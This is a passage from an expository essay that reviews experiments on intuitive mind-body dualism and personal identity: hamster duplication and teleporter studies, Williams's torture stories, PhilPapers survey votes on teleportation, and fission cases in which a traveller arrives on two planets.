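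The argument assumes that autistic people have a weaker theory of mind. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, reviews the failures of research meant to show this and calls the deficit explanation pseudoscientific. If he is right, autistic and non-autistic people may still differ in how they think about replicas, but Berent's explanation of the difference loses its support.

Berent found a similar pattern without relying on autism. Men in her 2023 sample did worse than women on a test of theory of mind, and were more likely to say that thoughts would emerge in the replica. Across the whole sample, people who did better on the test gave more dualist answers, with a correlation of 0.24. That accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation, and careless answering could produce some of the correlation. A person who clicks at random does badly on the test and shows no difference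 between thoughts and actions, so Berent's scoring would count them as both poor at reading minds and unusually physicalist.

#### Whether thoughts just seem fragile

People may also think of mental states as more delicate than scars. Someone who believes that a mind is what a brain does might worry that a machine could copy the position of every atom in a brain without restarting the brain's activity. Forstmann and Burgmer could reply that a memory of a sister survives a night's sleep, so it can't depend on all of that activity continuing without interruption.

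Berent gives a more general reply, based on beliefs about the afterlife. If thoughts simply seemed fragile, people should expect them to be lost both when the body dies and when it is copied. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* reports that people consider thoughts the traits most likely to persist after death and among the least likely to appear in a replica.

Her 2023 results are less clear. Participants rated thoughts lower than actions and emotions in the replica, but there was no significant difference between them in the afterlife. Fragility alone doesn't predict that change. However, the two lists of traits are hard to compare after death. One of the actions was squatting, and it isn't clear how someone could squat without a body. If participants rated thoughts lower because they are fragile and squatting lower because it is impossible, the two kinds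 of trait could easily have ended up with similar ratings.

#### How dualist the answers are

The same two tasks show how far people are from thinking of the mind as independent of the body. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026) gave both tasks to 99 young adults. Overall, the odds of a "yes" were about 2.6 times as high for the replica as for the afterlife. Someone who thought that minds can exist without bodies, and that copying a body does not copy the mind, should have said "yes" more often for the afterlife. Berent and colleagues nevertheless describe the participants as leaning towards dualism, because the gap between the replica and the afterlife was smaller for thoughts than for actions and emotions.

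Berent's account allows for such results because it treats dualism as one of several influences on people's judgments. *How to tell a dualist?* compares this to choosing a café. Two people may both want coffee that is cheap and tastes good, yet go to different cafés because they rank the two aims differently. Similarly, dualism may lead people to think of a person as a mind, while essentialism leads them to think of an inborn nature that lies in the body. Berent found, for example, that people thought knowing the difference between living and lifeless things would survive death better than knowing the difference between Paris and London, presumably because the first seems inborn.

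This account of mixed answers is sensible, but it makes the claim that people are dualists harder to test. A dualist answer supports the claim, while a physicalist answer may only mean that some other pressure was stronger. The account needs to predict which pressure will be stronger.

### Hard codes and gut feelings

Forstmann and Burgmer also argue that dualism is a default. On their view, even adults who have learned that the mind depends on the brain have a dualist first impression and must make an effort to correct it. If so, anything that uses up their attention or encourages them to trust first impressions should widen the gap between the duplicate's physical and mental ratings.

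In Study 2, 73 Mechanical Turk workers read about Jimmy and Bert while keeping either the code "1234567" or the code "n63#m1Q" in memory. In Study 3a, 62 German students first wrote a paragraph about a time when either their intuition or careful reasoning had led to a good outcome. Study 3b repeated this in a laboratory with 120 students. Forstmann and Burgmer left out six people from Study 3a and twelve from Study 3b who had not done the writing task properly.

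| Study | People analysed | Gap with hard code or intuition | Gap with easy code or reasoning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, memorising a code | 73 | 1.77 | 0.90 | .047 |
| 3a, writing task | 56 | 3.46 | 1.99 | .007 |
| 3b, writing task | 108 | 3.39 | 2.50 | .024 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the code or the writing task had no effect.

All three differences are in the predicted direction, which is some evidence for the prediction, but the samples are small. The difference in Study 3b is 0.44 standard deviations. If that is the true size of the effect, an experiment with only 56 people would detect it about a third of the time. The larger difference in Study 3a is therefore probably an overestimate.

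Study 2 has the highest p-value, just under the usual threshold of .05. Its published statistics also imply an odd split, with about 25 people given the hard code and 48 the easy one. If each person had an even chance of getting either code, a split that uneven would happen about one time in a hundred. Perhaps more of the people with the hard code gave up, in which case those who stayed may have differed from the easy-code group from the start.

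The size of the gap is also odd. Participants in Study 1a, who read the same story with nothing to memorise, had a gap of 1.86. The hard code was supposed to make people more dualist than usual, but the people who memorised it had about the same gap as those with no code. The people repeating "1234567" were the unusual group. This comparison is evidence against the default hypothesis, but it can't refute it because the samples were separate.

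#### What happened to the writing task

The writing task comes from a 2012 study by Amitai Shenhav, David Rand and Joshua Greene, in which people who wrote about successful intuition reported a stronger belief in God. FORRT's *Divine intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure.

Saribay, Yilmaz and Körpe (2020) made that attempt in *Does intuitive mindset influence belief in God?*. They registered their plan in advance, used the same two instructions as Forstmann and Burgmer, and analysed answers from 858 students in Istanbul. On a scale from 1 to 10, belief in God averaged 6.68 among students who wrote about intuition and 6.45 among those who wrote about reasoning. The difference was not significant.

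Saribay and colleagues also checked whether the task had changed how people think. Students who wrote about intuition said they trusted their intuition slightly more. All the students then tried three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The two groups did about equally well. Saribay and colleagues suspect that students could tell what the researchers wanted, so the task changed what they said about themselves but not how they reasoned.

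This doesn't show that Studies 3a and 3b were wrong. Their participants rated a hamster, and it is harder for participants to guess what a researcher wants from such ratings. But both studies depend on a task that failed to improve or impair reasoning in a sample about eight times as large as that of the larger study. Other ways of making people think analytically also have a mixed record. Saribay and colleagues list failures to reproduce the effects of showing people certain pictures and of making a task harder to process, but also one small Turkish study in which unscrambling sentences did reduce religious belief. They also warn that excluding people who don't follow the writing instructions, as Forstmann and Burgmer did, may leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

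Even if the effects are real, they show only that people give low mental ratings more easily than high ones. The thoughts "that's a different hamster" and "he's only just got here" also come quickly, and distraction could strengthen either one in someone who had no dualist first impression to correct.

### Asking people outright

After the hamster task in Study 3b, Forstmann and Burgmer asked the students directly about mind and body. The students chose which of seven drawings best matched their view. Each drawing showed two circles, labelled "body" and "mind", and the spacing ranged from far apart in the first drawing to close together in the last. The students also rated four statements, such as "Minds can exist independently of bodies".

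The intuitive dualism scores correlated weakly with both the choice of drawing (0.17, not quite significant) and agreement with the four statements (0.22, significant). Students' agreement with the four statements accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the hamster scores.

One of the two explanations Forstmann and Burgmer consider is poor measurement. The four statements had a reliability of only 0.43, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers, and unreliable questions weaken any correlation. Correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.34 if the hamster score were free of error. Nearly nine-tenths of the variation would still remain unexplained.

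They are more interested in the explanation that intuitive and stated dualism are partly independent. A student might have learned in biology class that the mind depends on the brain and still feel that Bert lacks Jimmy's memories. In line with this, students who wrote about intuition gave more dualist answers about the hamster but chose much the same drawings as the others.

Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, provide some independent support. Their participants sorted words as quickly as they could, pressing one key if a word belonged to either of two categories on the screen and another key if it belonged to neither. People responded more readily to words for bodies when the other category was "object" than when it was "stuff", but this made no difference to words for minds. In later experiments, pairing minds with "airy" helped people more than pairing them with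 "solid", including people who explicitly rejected dualism. So people can have associations that their stated beliefs don't reveal. But an association doesn't amount to a belief, since someone may find that "thought" goes better with "airy" than with "solid" and still expect a copied brain to have the same thoughts.

A third explanation is that the hamster score mostly measures something else, such as distrust of the machine, strictness about the word "remember" or a feeling that Bert is a different hamster. We would then expect it to correlate only weakly with stated dualism. By contrast, *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* (Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen, 2013), a web survey of 850 people, found that stated dualism was strongly related to belief in an afterlife. People probably think about souls when they answer questions about dualism or the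 afterlife, but few will do so when they rate a hamster's limp.

The correlations don't show whether the score reflects hidden dualism or something else. The case for dualism would be stronger if the score also predicted another sign of dualism that doesn't involve copying, such as the results of Berent and Sansiveri's sorting task.

### Where dualist intuitions might come from

Even if some of the drop in mental ratings reflects dualism, researchers disagree about whether people are naturally dualists. Forstmann and Burgmer think that people start out as dualists and learn about the brain later. Many scholars also explain the widespread belief in gods, ghosts and souls by saying that people naturally think of minds as separable from bodies. Barlev and Shtulman (2021), in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods*, argue instead that adults can learn to think this way, but only with help from their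 culture, and that bodiless minds remain counterintuitive.

An earlier study of Christians, *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019), reports that believers' intuitions about persons as physical beings coexist with what they have learned about God, the Holy Spirit and Jesus, and interfere with it. This also suggests that people don't start out as dualists, since dualists should find a God without a body relatively easy to believe in.

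The adult hamster studies can't settle this disagreement. The participants were American and German, and Forstmann and Burgmer point out that both countries combine a religious tradition of immortal souls with widespread respect for science. People there could have started with dualism and learned physicalism, or learned both. The effects of distraction don't separate these possibilities, because distracted people also fall back on things they learned long ago. The children's version is better evidence that dualism starts early, but five-year-olds are old enough to have learned it from hearing about heaven.

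*Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, by Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, found that most answers about death in six populations, including non-Western societies, were not dualist. It suggests that the default is "intuitive materialism", the view that mental states end when the body dies. *Davinci the Dualist* accepts that dualist beliefs differ between cultures and change with age, but argues that learning alone doesn't explain why they appear in so many places, including small-scale societies.

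In *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, Mazor (2025) offers another explanation for the spread of dualist beliefs. He thinks people hold these beliefs because expressing them benefits them socially. Someone who says that pain is more than an electrical signal seems likely to care about other people's pain. Someone who can imagine having been born as another person seems likely to be fair, and someone who believes in free will seems likely to accept blame. People therefore prefer dualists as friends and partners, and have a reason to present themselves as dualists. The easiest way to do that convincingly is to believe in dualism, so they deceive themselves first. Mazor developed this part of the theory with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Mazor calls it radical and adds that other explanations, including Bloom's, are probably needed too.

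Mazor cites the children's hamster study as evidence that dualist intuitions are deep-seated, so he assumes the interpretation that the rival explanations cast doubt on. His proposal also fits the adult results rather badly. If people displayed dualism to benefit their reputation, they should appear most dualist when asked for their opinion. But in Study 3b, the students' ratings of the hamster looked strongly dualist, while their opinions, which they gave by choosing a drawing, averaged about 3.1 out of 7, on the physicalist side of the midpoint.

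Mazor could answer that students at a university also want to seem scientific, and that they express dualism when they aren't thinking about it. He gives examples from neuroscientists, who write sentences like "The brain decides when you will experience pain" as though "you" were someone other than the brain. He and Caviola are testing some of the theory's predictions. Copying stories could be another test, because the theory seems to imply that people will give a duplicate lower mental ratings when they expect a potential friend to see their answers.

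## Whether a teleported traveller survives, and whether the original matter counts

When a duplicator copies Jimmy the hamster, a participant who thinks the copy lacks Jimmy's memories can suppose that Jimmy still has them. A teleporter leaves only one hamster, so if that hamster lacks the memories, they are gone.

Forstmann and Burgmer used a teleporter in their last two studies. In Study 4a, participants still rated the hamster that came out 0.97 points higher physically than mentally on average, even though 20 of the 80 gave him full marks for both. The other 60 must therefore have averaged about 5.9 for his body and 4.6 for his mind, a gap of roughly 1.3. Full marks don't necessarily indicate physicalism, since a dualist who thinks the hamster's soul follows him to the second chamber would give them too.

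Participants who thought the machine had killed Jimmy and built a replacement had to decide which hamster the questions were about. Few can have answered about the dead hamster, because the physical ratings would then have been much lower. But some may have hesitated to attribute Jimmy's past to the replacement.

### New molecules and old ones

In Study 4b, 150 people read one of two teleporter stories. In the recreation story, the machine builds the hamster from basic chemical elements while destroying the original. In the reassembly story, it separates all the hamster's molecules, sends them through a pipe to the second chamber, and uses the scan to put them back together. Forstmann and Burgmer changed the picture of the machine to match each story.

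| Hamster built from | People | Physical rating | Mental rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New molecules | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| Original molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 | 0.37 |

The first row repeats Study 4a with new people, and the result is nearly the same, so it looks reliable. The difference between the two gaps is 0.48 (p = .033), which is moderate evidence from a single experiment. The effect is small, with the choice of molecules accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in the gap.

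If the difference is real, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people agree with Descartes. Replacing a hamster's atoms should not remove anything from a non-physical mind. The mind's connection to the body should also work equally well with new carbon atoms, since, as Forstmann and Burgmer point out, carbon atoms are indistinguishable. A follower of Descartes could add that each mind is tied to its own atoms, but nothing in the basic view suggests this. The result is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that people are consistent physicalists about memory and fear, because the two hamsters have the same brain structure.

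This result led Forstmann and Burgmer to call people "essentialistic dualists". They think people believe that each part of a living thing contains its mental essence, so any molecules can rebuild the body, but mostly the original ones carry the mind. They compare this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank is replaced. They leave open whether people picture the essence as spread evenly through the body or concentrated in the brain. A scenario in which the machine reuses the original molecules only for the brain, or only for the rest of the body, could test this.

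One problem with this reading is that hamsters constantly take in new atoms by eating and lose old ones, and nobody thinks their minds gradually disappear as a result. Perhaps people think an essence can pass to new matter if the replacement is slow enough. In that case, the original atoms matter less than how the machine replaces them.

### Other explanations for the difference

Participants may have trusted the machine that reused the original molecules more than the one that used new ones. They rated the reassembled hamster's body higher, as well as his mind, though the difference in body ratings just missed significance (p = .058). Forstmann and Burgmer checked this by looking only at the participants, about half the sample, who gave the hamster's body the highest possible rating. Their ratings of his mind still clearly differed, at 6.87 with the original molecules and 6.10 with new ones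 (p = .004).

This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but the check loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people rated the body after reading their story. The published figures imply that about 57 per cent of the reassembly group gave full marks, compared with about 47 per cent of the recreation group, so the two subgroups may contain different sorts of people. Someone can also trust both machines to preserve a limp but only one to preserve a brain, since putting the original pieces back in order might seem easier than making every piece from scratch.

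The stories also differed in wording. The machine "destroyed" the original hamster in one and "disintegrated" him in the other, so readers of the first had more reason to think he had died.

The two stories also differ in continuity. In the reassembly story, Jimmy's matter travels through a pipe from one chamber to the other, while in the recreation story only information is sent. Forstmann and Burgmer appeal to continuity to explain why the mental rating stayed below the physical one even with the original molecules (p = .002). They suggest that taking a hamster apart interrupts his existence, and that people may think a mind does not come through an interruption unaltered. If so, continuity could also explain some of the difference between the two stories. A third story could separate continuity from original matter. In it, the machine would replace Jimmy's molecules a few at a time while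 he ran around his cage, so he would end up with entirely new matter but no interruption. High mental ratings would suggest that people care more about continuity than about keeping the same atoms.

Another explanation requires no belief in a mental essence. Suppose Nadia, the physicalist who uses "remember" strictly, also thinks that an animal taken apart and put back together is the same animal, but that one built from new matter is a replacement. She will say that the reassembled hamster remembers his sister and the recreated one does not. If she gives 7 for everything else, the mental rating is 7 for the first hamster and 6 for the second, a difference of 1, which is slightly larger than the actual 0.80.

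Nadia's strictness about one word can't be the whole explanation, because in Study 4a the six mental ratings rose and fell together almost perfectly. The thought "this is a different hamster" would also have had to affect participants' answers about fear and feeling at home, which seems quite possible. Such an effect would also help explain why the reassembled hamster got higher physical ratings, since the same thought could affect answers about the scar.

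On this explanation, the original matter counts because people think it makes the traveller Jimmy, and their answers about his mind follow from that. On Forstmann and Burgmer's explanation, the matter counts because it carries the mind. Asking participants whether the hamster was Jimmy would have helped to choose between them, but the two studies asked only about his properties. (Weaver and Turri did ask about the identity of a lone traveller, as a comparison for travellers who split in two.)

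### Williams's two stories

Philosophers have usually been more interested in whether the traveller survives than in what he retains. Their best-known evidence that people's answers about survival are unstable comes from Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970).

In the first of his two stories, a machine is about to put A's memories and character into B's body, and B's into A's. Both learn in advance that one of the resulting people will be tortured, and each can say which body it should be. Suppose A, for selfish reasons, asks for his current body to be tortured. Afterwards, the person in B's body remembers making that request and is relieved that it worked. A seems to have moved to B's body and chosen wisely.

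In the second story, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. According to the notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023*, you next learn that you will lose some of your memories before the torture. Then you learn that your character will change too, and that you will have a fictional person's memories. Finally, you learn that the new memories and character will come from a real person. None of this makes the prospect less frightening, and Williams thinks you should still expect to feel the pain.

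But the second story describes what happens to A in the first. His body loses its memories and character, acquires B's, and then suffers. A seems to escape the suffering when the story is told as an exchange, but not when it is told as a threat. Williams trusted the reaction to the threat more and took it to favour the view that a person stays with their body.

### What people say about the stories

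Williams relied on his own reactions and his readers'. Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, tested whether other people share them.

Tierney, Howard and colleagues report in *How Many of Us are There?* that Nichols and Bruno began with general questions. When asked what a future person would need in order to be the same person as you, over 70 per cent of participants mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality. Over 80 per cent rejected the statement that a future person could be you without any of your memories.

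Nichols and Bruno also repeated an earlier experiment about an imaginary operation in which surgeons move a patient's brain into a new body. On a scale from 0 to 9, agreement that the patient was still the same individual averaged 5.95 when the memories survived the operation and 4.09 when they did not.

A case based on Williams's second story produced a very different answer. Participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would give them a series of painful injections. Most agreed that "you will feel the pain". So people who say in general that they could not exist without their memories also seem to expect to feel pain after losing them.

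Williams suspected that his two stories drew different reactions because he had told the first about A and B and the second about "you". That is apparently not the reason, because Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern when they told both stories in the first person and when they told both in the third.

The contradiction is weaker than it seems, because the average of 4.09 for the patient without memories is only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4.5. Participants were therefore either unsure or divided. Nichols and Bruno also asked people directly whether mind or body matters more for survival. Most chose the mind, but *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* calculates that the majority was too small to rule out an even split.

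The wording of the questions also matters. *One—But Not the Same* discusses the story of a man who was a boy, then a soldier, then a general. Anyone who tells the story using "he" throughout has already treated him as one individual, however much he has changed. Similarly, "will you feel the pain?" uses "you" for whoever is on the table after the operation. A participant who is sure the patient will be in pain, but has no opinion about personal identity, has to answer "yes" or object to the pronoun.

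### Whether shifting answers are worthless

In other areas, psychologists treat this kind of shift as a sign of bias. People prefer an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent death rate, although the risk is the same. If descriptions affect judgements about survival in the same way, philosophers shouldn't build theories on those judgements.

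Tierney and colleagues, who include Nichols, reply that people have two ideas of what a person is and use them for different purposes. In one, a person is a set of psychological traits, and in the other, a person is closer to a living organism. If so, the two answers to Williams's stories don't contradict each other, just as "the bank is closed" doesn't contradict "the bank is muddy" when "bank" has a different meaning in each.

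Their own experiments offer some support. In one, 182 people read either that a person's core characteristics change a great deal or that they stay much the same. They then imagined that they had cheated in an exam and said how much punishment they would deserve if the school found out now. Those who had read that people change thought they deserved less punishment if they had cheated a year ago, but not if they had cheated last week. In another, 132 people read the same material and then imagined a coming root canal. What they had read had no detectable effect on their anxiety.

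The second result is weaker evidence than the first. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a passage about how people change is much milder than an operation that wipes out a mind. Still, both results fit what Nichols and Bruno found. People seem to take traits into account when they think about blame but not when they think about pain.

Tierney and colleagues attribute the difference to how memory works. A woman who remembers falling off a bicycle at twelve takes the child to be herself, however much her character has changed since. Imagining the future uses some of the same mechanisms as remembering the past, so she can picture herself in a dentist's chair without considering what her personality will be by then.

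This is a plausible explanation of why people expect to feel the pain, but it also gives sceptics an argument. If we imagine ourselves feeling any future pain without considering whether our memories and character will remain, we would do so even if we could not survive without them. In that case, being able to imagine the pain easily is poor evidence that we would be there to feel it.

#### A larger test

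*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* offers a different defence, arguing that the supposed contradiction does not exist. Its first experiment used versions of both stories. In the brain-transplant story, the patient's memories either survived the move to a new body or did not. In the other, doctors deliberately wiped the patient's mind, and the rest of the procedure either worked or went wrong. Half the versions of each story included painful injections. Each of the 733 people in the final sample read one version and answered one yes-or-no question about it.

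A clear majority in every group gave the answer that implied survival. More people thought that the patient survived the transplant when the memories did, but most thought so even when the memories were lost. On these results, most people don't treat memory as necessary for survival in either story.

A second set of experiments, with another 1,109 people, tested whether changes to the stories would alter this pattern. Telling participants explicitly that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after the operation made no difference. Neither did replacing the doctors, who presumably want their patients to live, with scientists who didn't care. Another variation gave the person who woke up a new name, to help participants imagine that someone new had come into existence. In one of the two stories in which the procedure failed, fewer people then said that the patient survived,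 but they were still a majority.

The paper suggests that people require very little for someone to count as having survived. They may believe in a "featureless soul", which can persist without any particular memories or body. Or they may have several ideas of survival, the most basic of which is easy to satisfy.

A more ordinary possibility is that people understood "Do you survive the procedure?" as patients normally would, to mean leaving the hospital alive. A man who wakes up with total amnesia has survived in this sense, and a participant can say so without any theory of souls. Removing the stream of consciousness wouldn't change that answer, since patients routinely lose consciousness under a general anaesthetic and survive.

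The experiments also don't entirely remove the effect that worried the sceptics. When the procedure failed, more people gave the survival answer in the versions with painful injections than in those without. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly 15 to 25 percentage points in both stories. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain this. One possible explanation is that they also changed the question. They asked people in the groups without injections whether they survived, and people in the groups with injections whether they would feel the pain.

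A majority in every group also doesn't show that individuals are consistent, because each person read only one version of the story. More than half of the people who started the first experiment are missing from the results, mostly because they failed a comprehension check. The check was reasonable, but it means the results describe people who read unusual stories carefully.

These studies make it hard to treat answers about any one story as proof of what people think a person is. The answers are still informative, because in both the older transplant experiment and the newer one, people were less confident that someone survived if all their memories were lost. The size of this drop seems to depend on whether the question makes people think of a personality, a patient or a body in pain. A participant in a teleporter study may therefore give different answers to "does he survive?", "is he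 the same person?" and "will he feel it if someone pinches him?"

### How philosophers vote

Philosophers know these arguments and still disagree. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has twice asked professional philosophers about a teleporter. As the physicist Sean Carroll (2009) pointed out in *Who Are You?*, the entire question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?"

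In 2009, 337 of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards survival, 290 accepted or leaned towards death, and 304 gave another answer or none. The 2020 figures depend on which respondents are counted. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the totals for all respondents, while *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) compares the 2009 figures with those for similar departments in 2020.

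| Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| 2020, all who answered | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% |

The last row excludes people who skipped the question. It adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some respondents chose more than one answer.

Most of the shift between the first and last rows towards the view that the traveller dies comes from the wider range of philosophers in the 2020 survey, rather than from philosophers changing their minds. In the comparable departments, survival was still slightly ahead. Among the people who took part in both surveys, support for survival fell from 39.5 to 35.9 per cent and support for death rose from 32.9 to 33.8 per cent.

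The survey also shows that we can infer little about someone's view of the mind from a vote for death. In 2020, about 900 respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism, but only about 555 chose survival, so at least 345 physicalists did not. Even if all 210 people who skipped the teleporter question were physicalists, at least 135 physicalists considered it and gave an answer other than survival. These philosophers presumably accept that the person who steps out has the traveller's memories and feelings, but not all of them accept that he is the traveller.

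Thinking that identity depends on psychology doesn't settle whether the traveller survives, either. About 705 respondents favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 150 more than chose survival. Some may think, like the stricter psychological theorists Parfit describes, that psychological continuity needs its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Philosophers' answers about the teleporter correlate strongly with their answers about mind uploading (0.65), so many seem to have a settled opinion about whether a person can outlast the original brain.

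Arguments have not settled the disagreement. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that there is no relevant difference between teleportation and ordinary survival, so anyone who survives an ordinary day would also survive teleportation to a moon of Saturn. It adds that the same argument may show that we have little reason to care about survival at all. A reader who finds that conclusion absurd could take it as a reason to reject the argument and refuse to be teleported.

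Psychologists can't appeal to expert opinion to show which lay answer is a mistake, because the experts are split. Of the philosophers who answered in 2020, about two-fifths agree with people who say that the machine killed Jimmy, and over a third agree with people who say that he arrived safely. If there is a fact about whether the traveller survives, many of these philosophers are wrong about it.

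On retention, however, physicalism does imply that an exact copy of Jimmy's brain would fear the intern just as Jimmy did. A physicalist can therefore say that participants who accepted the story but doubted that the copy would feel this fear were wrong. That criticism still depends on physicalism, which 52 per cent of the philosophers favoured and 32 per cent opposed.

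## Whether one person can be in two places

If a teleporter sends a record of a traveller to two planets, two men step out with equally good claims to be him. Philosophers call this fission. In several experiments, a majority of people without philosophical training said the traveller was on both planets. Many philosophers take it as obvious that he can't be both men, and they have assumed that everyone else's idea of a person rules this out too.

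### Three claims that conflict

Here "A" names the traveller, "B" the man who arrives on Venus, and "C" the man who arrives on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the usual account of identity, as the relation that each thing bears to itself and to no other thing. Identity is symmetric, so if A is B, then B is A. It is also transitive, so if B is A and A is C, then B is C. Anyone who says that A is both B and C must therefore accept that B is C.

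Yet B and C seem to be two people because, as Parfit noted in the Branch-Line Case, C feels nothing if someone pinches B. It is tempting to claim that A is B, that A is C, and that B is not C, but at least one of these claims is false. Rejecting only "A is B" or only "A is C" would be arbitrary, because B and C are equally good candidates for being A.

One solution is to accept that B is C, so that one person has two bodies, much as one company can have two offices. This keeps identity transitive, but we would have to say, oddly, that A both feels the pinch and doesn't feel it, unless we always add "on Venus" and "on Mars". Some philosophers instead hold that identity is always relative to a kind of thing, so B and C might be the same person but different animals.

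Someone who says that the traveller is on both planets breaks the rule that one person can be in only one place at a time. They break the transitivity of identity only if they also think that the men on the two planets are different people. Researchers do not always distinguish between these two violations.

### Parfit's answer

Parfit rejects both "A is B" and "A is C", but denies that this makes fission as bad as death. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) explain in *Putting your money where your self is* that, for Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological connectedness with the right kind of cause, which he calls Relation R. Unlike identity, Relation R can branch, so A can be closely connected to both B and C even if B and C are not closely connected to each other. Similarly, a shade of blue may look the same as each of two other shades that look different from each other.

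In an earlier paper, from 1971, Parfit accepted that one person could have two separate streams of experience. He imagined being able to disconnect and reconnect the two halves of his brain at will. In a maths exam, he sees two ways to solve the last problem but has time for only one, so he divides his mind, works on both at once, and reunites it to write down the answer. Parfit thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his. Weaver and Turri quote his two reasons, that the mind was soon reunited and that there was only one body. He thought two bodies living at opposite ends of the earth would have to be different people.

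### Nozick's rule

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to decide which later being, if any, is the original. His closest continuer theory can be written as a series of questions:

1. Does anything that exists later have any claim to be the original? If not, the original no longer exists.
2. Is any of these continuers close enough to the original? If not, the original no longer exists.
3. Is one of them clearly closer than all the others? If so, that one is the original. If two tie for closest, the original no longer exists.

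Closeness is a weighted total of features such as memory and bodily continuity, and Nozick lets each person choose the weights. Suppose Ruth splits into one woman with her memories and another with her personality and body. If Ruth gives memory a weight of 6, personality 3 and body 1, the first woman scores 6 to the second's 4, so the first is Ruth. With weights of 4, 4 and 2, the second woman is Ruth, by 6 to 4. With 5, 4 and 1, they tie, and Ruth no longer exists. Nozick thinks that people with different weights can give different answers to the same case and all be right about themselves.

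On this theory, the traveller survives on Venus if the machine on Mars breaks down, but stops existing if both machines work. His connection to the man on Venus is the same either way. Readers who find it absurd that his survival on Venus could depend on the machine on Mars breaking down may prefer Parfit's view that identity is not what matters.

### Derek visits his wife and his mother

Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary judgements follow the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. In their first experiment, 100 people read about Derek, who in the year 2450 has a "Quantum Teletransporter" in his house on Earth. In one version, he asks the machine to send him both to his wife on Venus and to his mother on Mars. The machine scans him, and a figure steps out on each planet and gets a hug. His house on Earth is then empty. In the control version, he visits only his wife,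 while his mother hugs someone delivering her medication.

In the control version, 86 per cent of participants said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother. In the version with two arrivals, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both women. When asked to tick every place where Derek was at the end of the story, 56 per cent ticked both Venus and Mars.

Five more experiments changed the story to deal with possible objections.

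| Experiment | What was new | People who read about two Dereks | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleporter to wife and mother | 50 | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | Half of his brain in each of two bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% |
| 3 | No greetings; he fetches clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | The men stay for a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% |
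| 5 | The men gain or lose five pounds | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | A shorter story with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% |

Experiment 2 used a brain operation instead of a teleporter, in case *Star Trek* had made participants too willing to accept teleportation. Doctors copy all of Derek's memories, emotions and traits into both halves of his brain and put each half into a new body grown from his cells. Experiment 3 removed the loving relatives, because participants might have taken their word for who had arrived or might not have wanted to disappoint them. Derek instead has to fetch either a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars, or an infant daughter and an infant son. It made no detectable difference which he fetched. The same was true of how long the men stayed in Experiment 4 and whether their weights changed in the same direction in Experiment 5.

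In Experiments 3 to 6, the two men are separated only briefly. Both step back into their machines, and a single man appears on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. When one man has gained five pounds and the other has lost five, the man on Earth weighs what Derek weighed at the start. Parfit gave a quick reunion as one of his reasons for saying that a single person took the maths exam, so these four experiments contradict only his claim about separate bodies. They do not test what people would say if the two men stayed on different planets permanently.

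From Experiment 3 onwards, Weaver and Turri also changed the question about Derek's location, asking where he had been "at any point in the story". This probably explains some of the jump in the last column. Even in Experiment 6's control story, in which a maid collects the trousers, 19 per cent of participants placed Derek on both planets.

The first two experiments are therefore the best evidence about men who stay apart, and only about half of their participants put Derek in both places. With 50 people, a result of 56 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 42 to 70 per cent. A later, larger experiment in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) also found a majority for both places. In it, Derek went to a friend's house and a relative's house, and the two men were not merged. When asked who was Derek at the end, 62 per cent of 138 people chose "both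 persons".

Most participants do not seem to have violated transitivity. Someone who thinks that Derek is both B and C must, by transitivity, accept that B is C. In Experiment 4, 82 per cent agreed that "the same person" retrieved the shirt and the trousers, which, taken at face value, means they accepted this.

### Icebergs and animals

Weaver and Turri got the idea for their experiments from research on objects and animals. In 2006, Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman described a machine that makes two duplicates of an animal and destroys the original's matter. Many participants said that both duplicates were the original. In 2011, Rips published experiments about an iceberg that breaks into two parts, one to the east and one to the west. In the basic version, between 32 and 54 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment, said that both parts were the original iceberg.

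People say "both" about icebergs without believing that an iceberg has a soul that can be in two places. Whatever leads them to that answer could also lead them to say "both" about Derek, so his case tells us little about whether they think his mind is separate from his body.

### Compensation for a hyperspace accident

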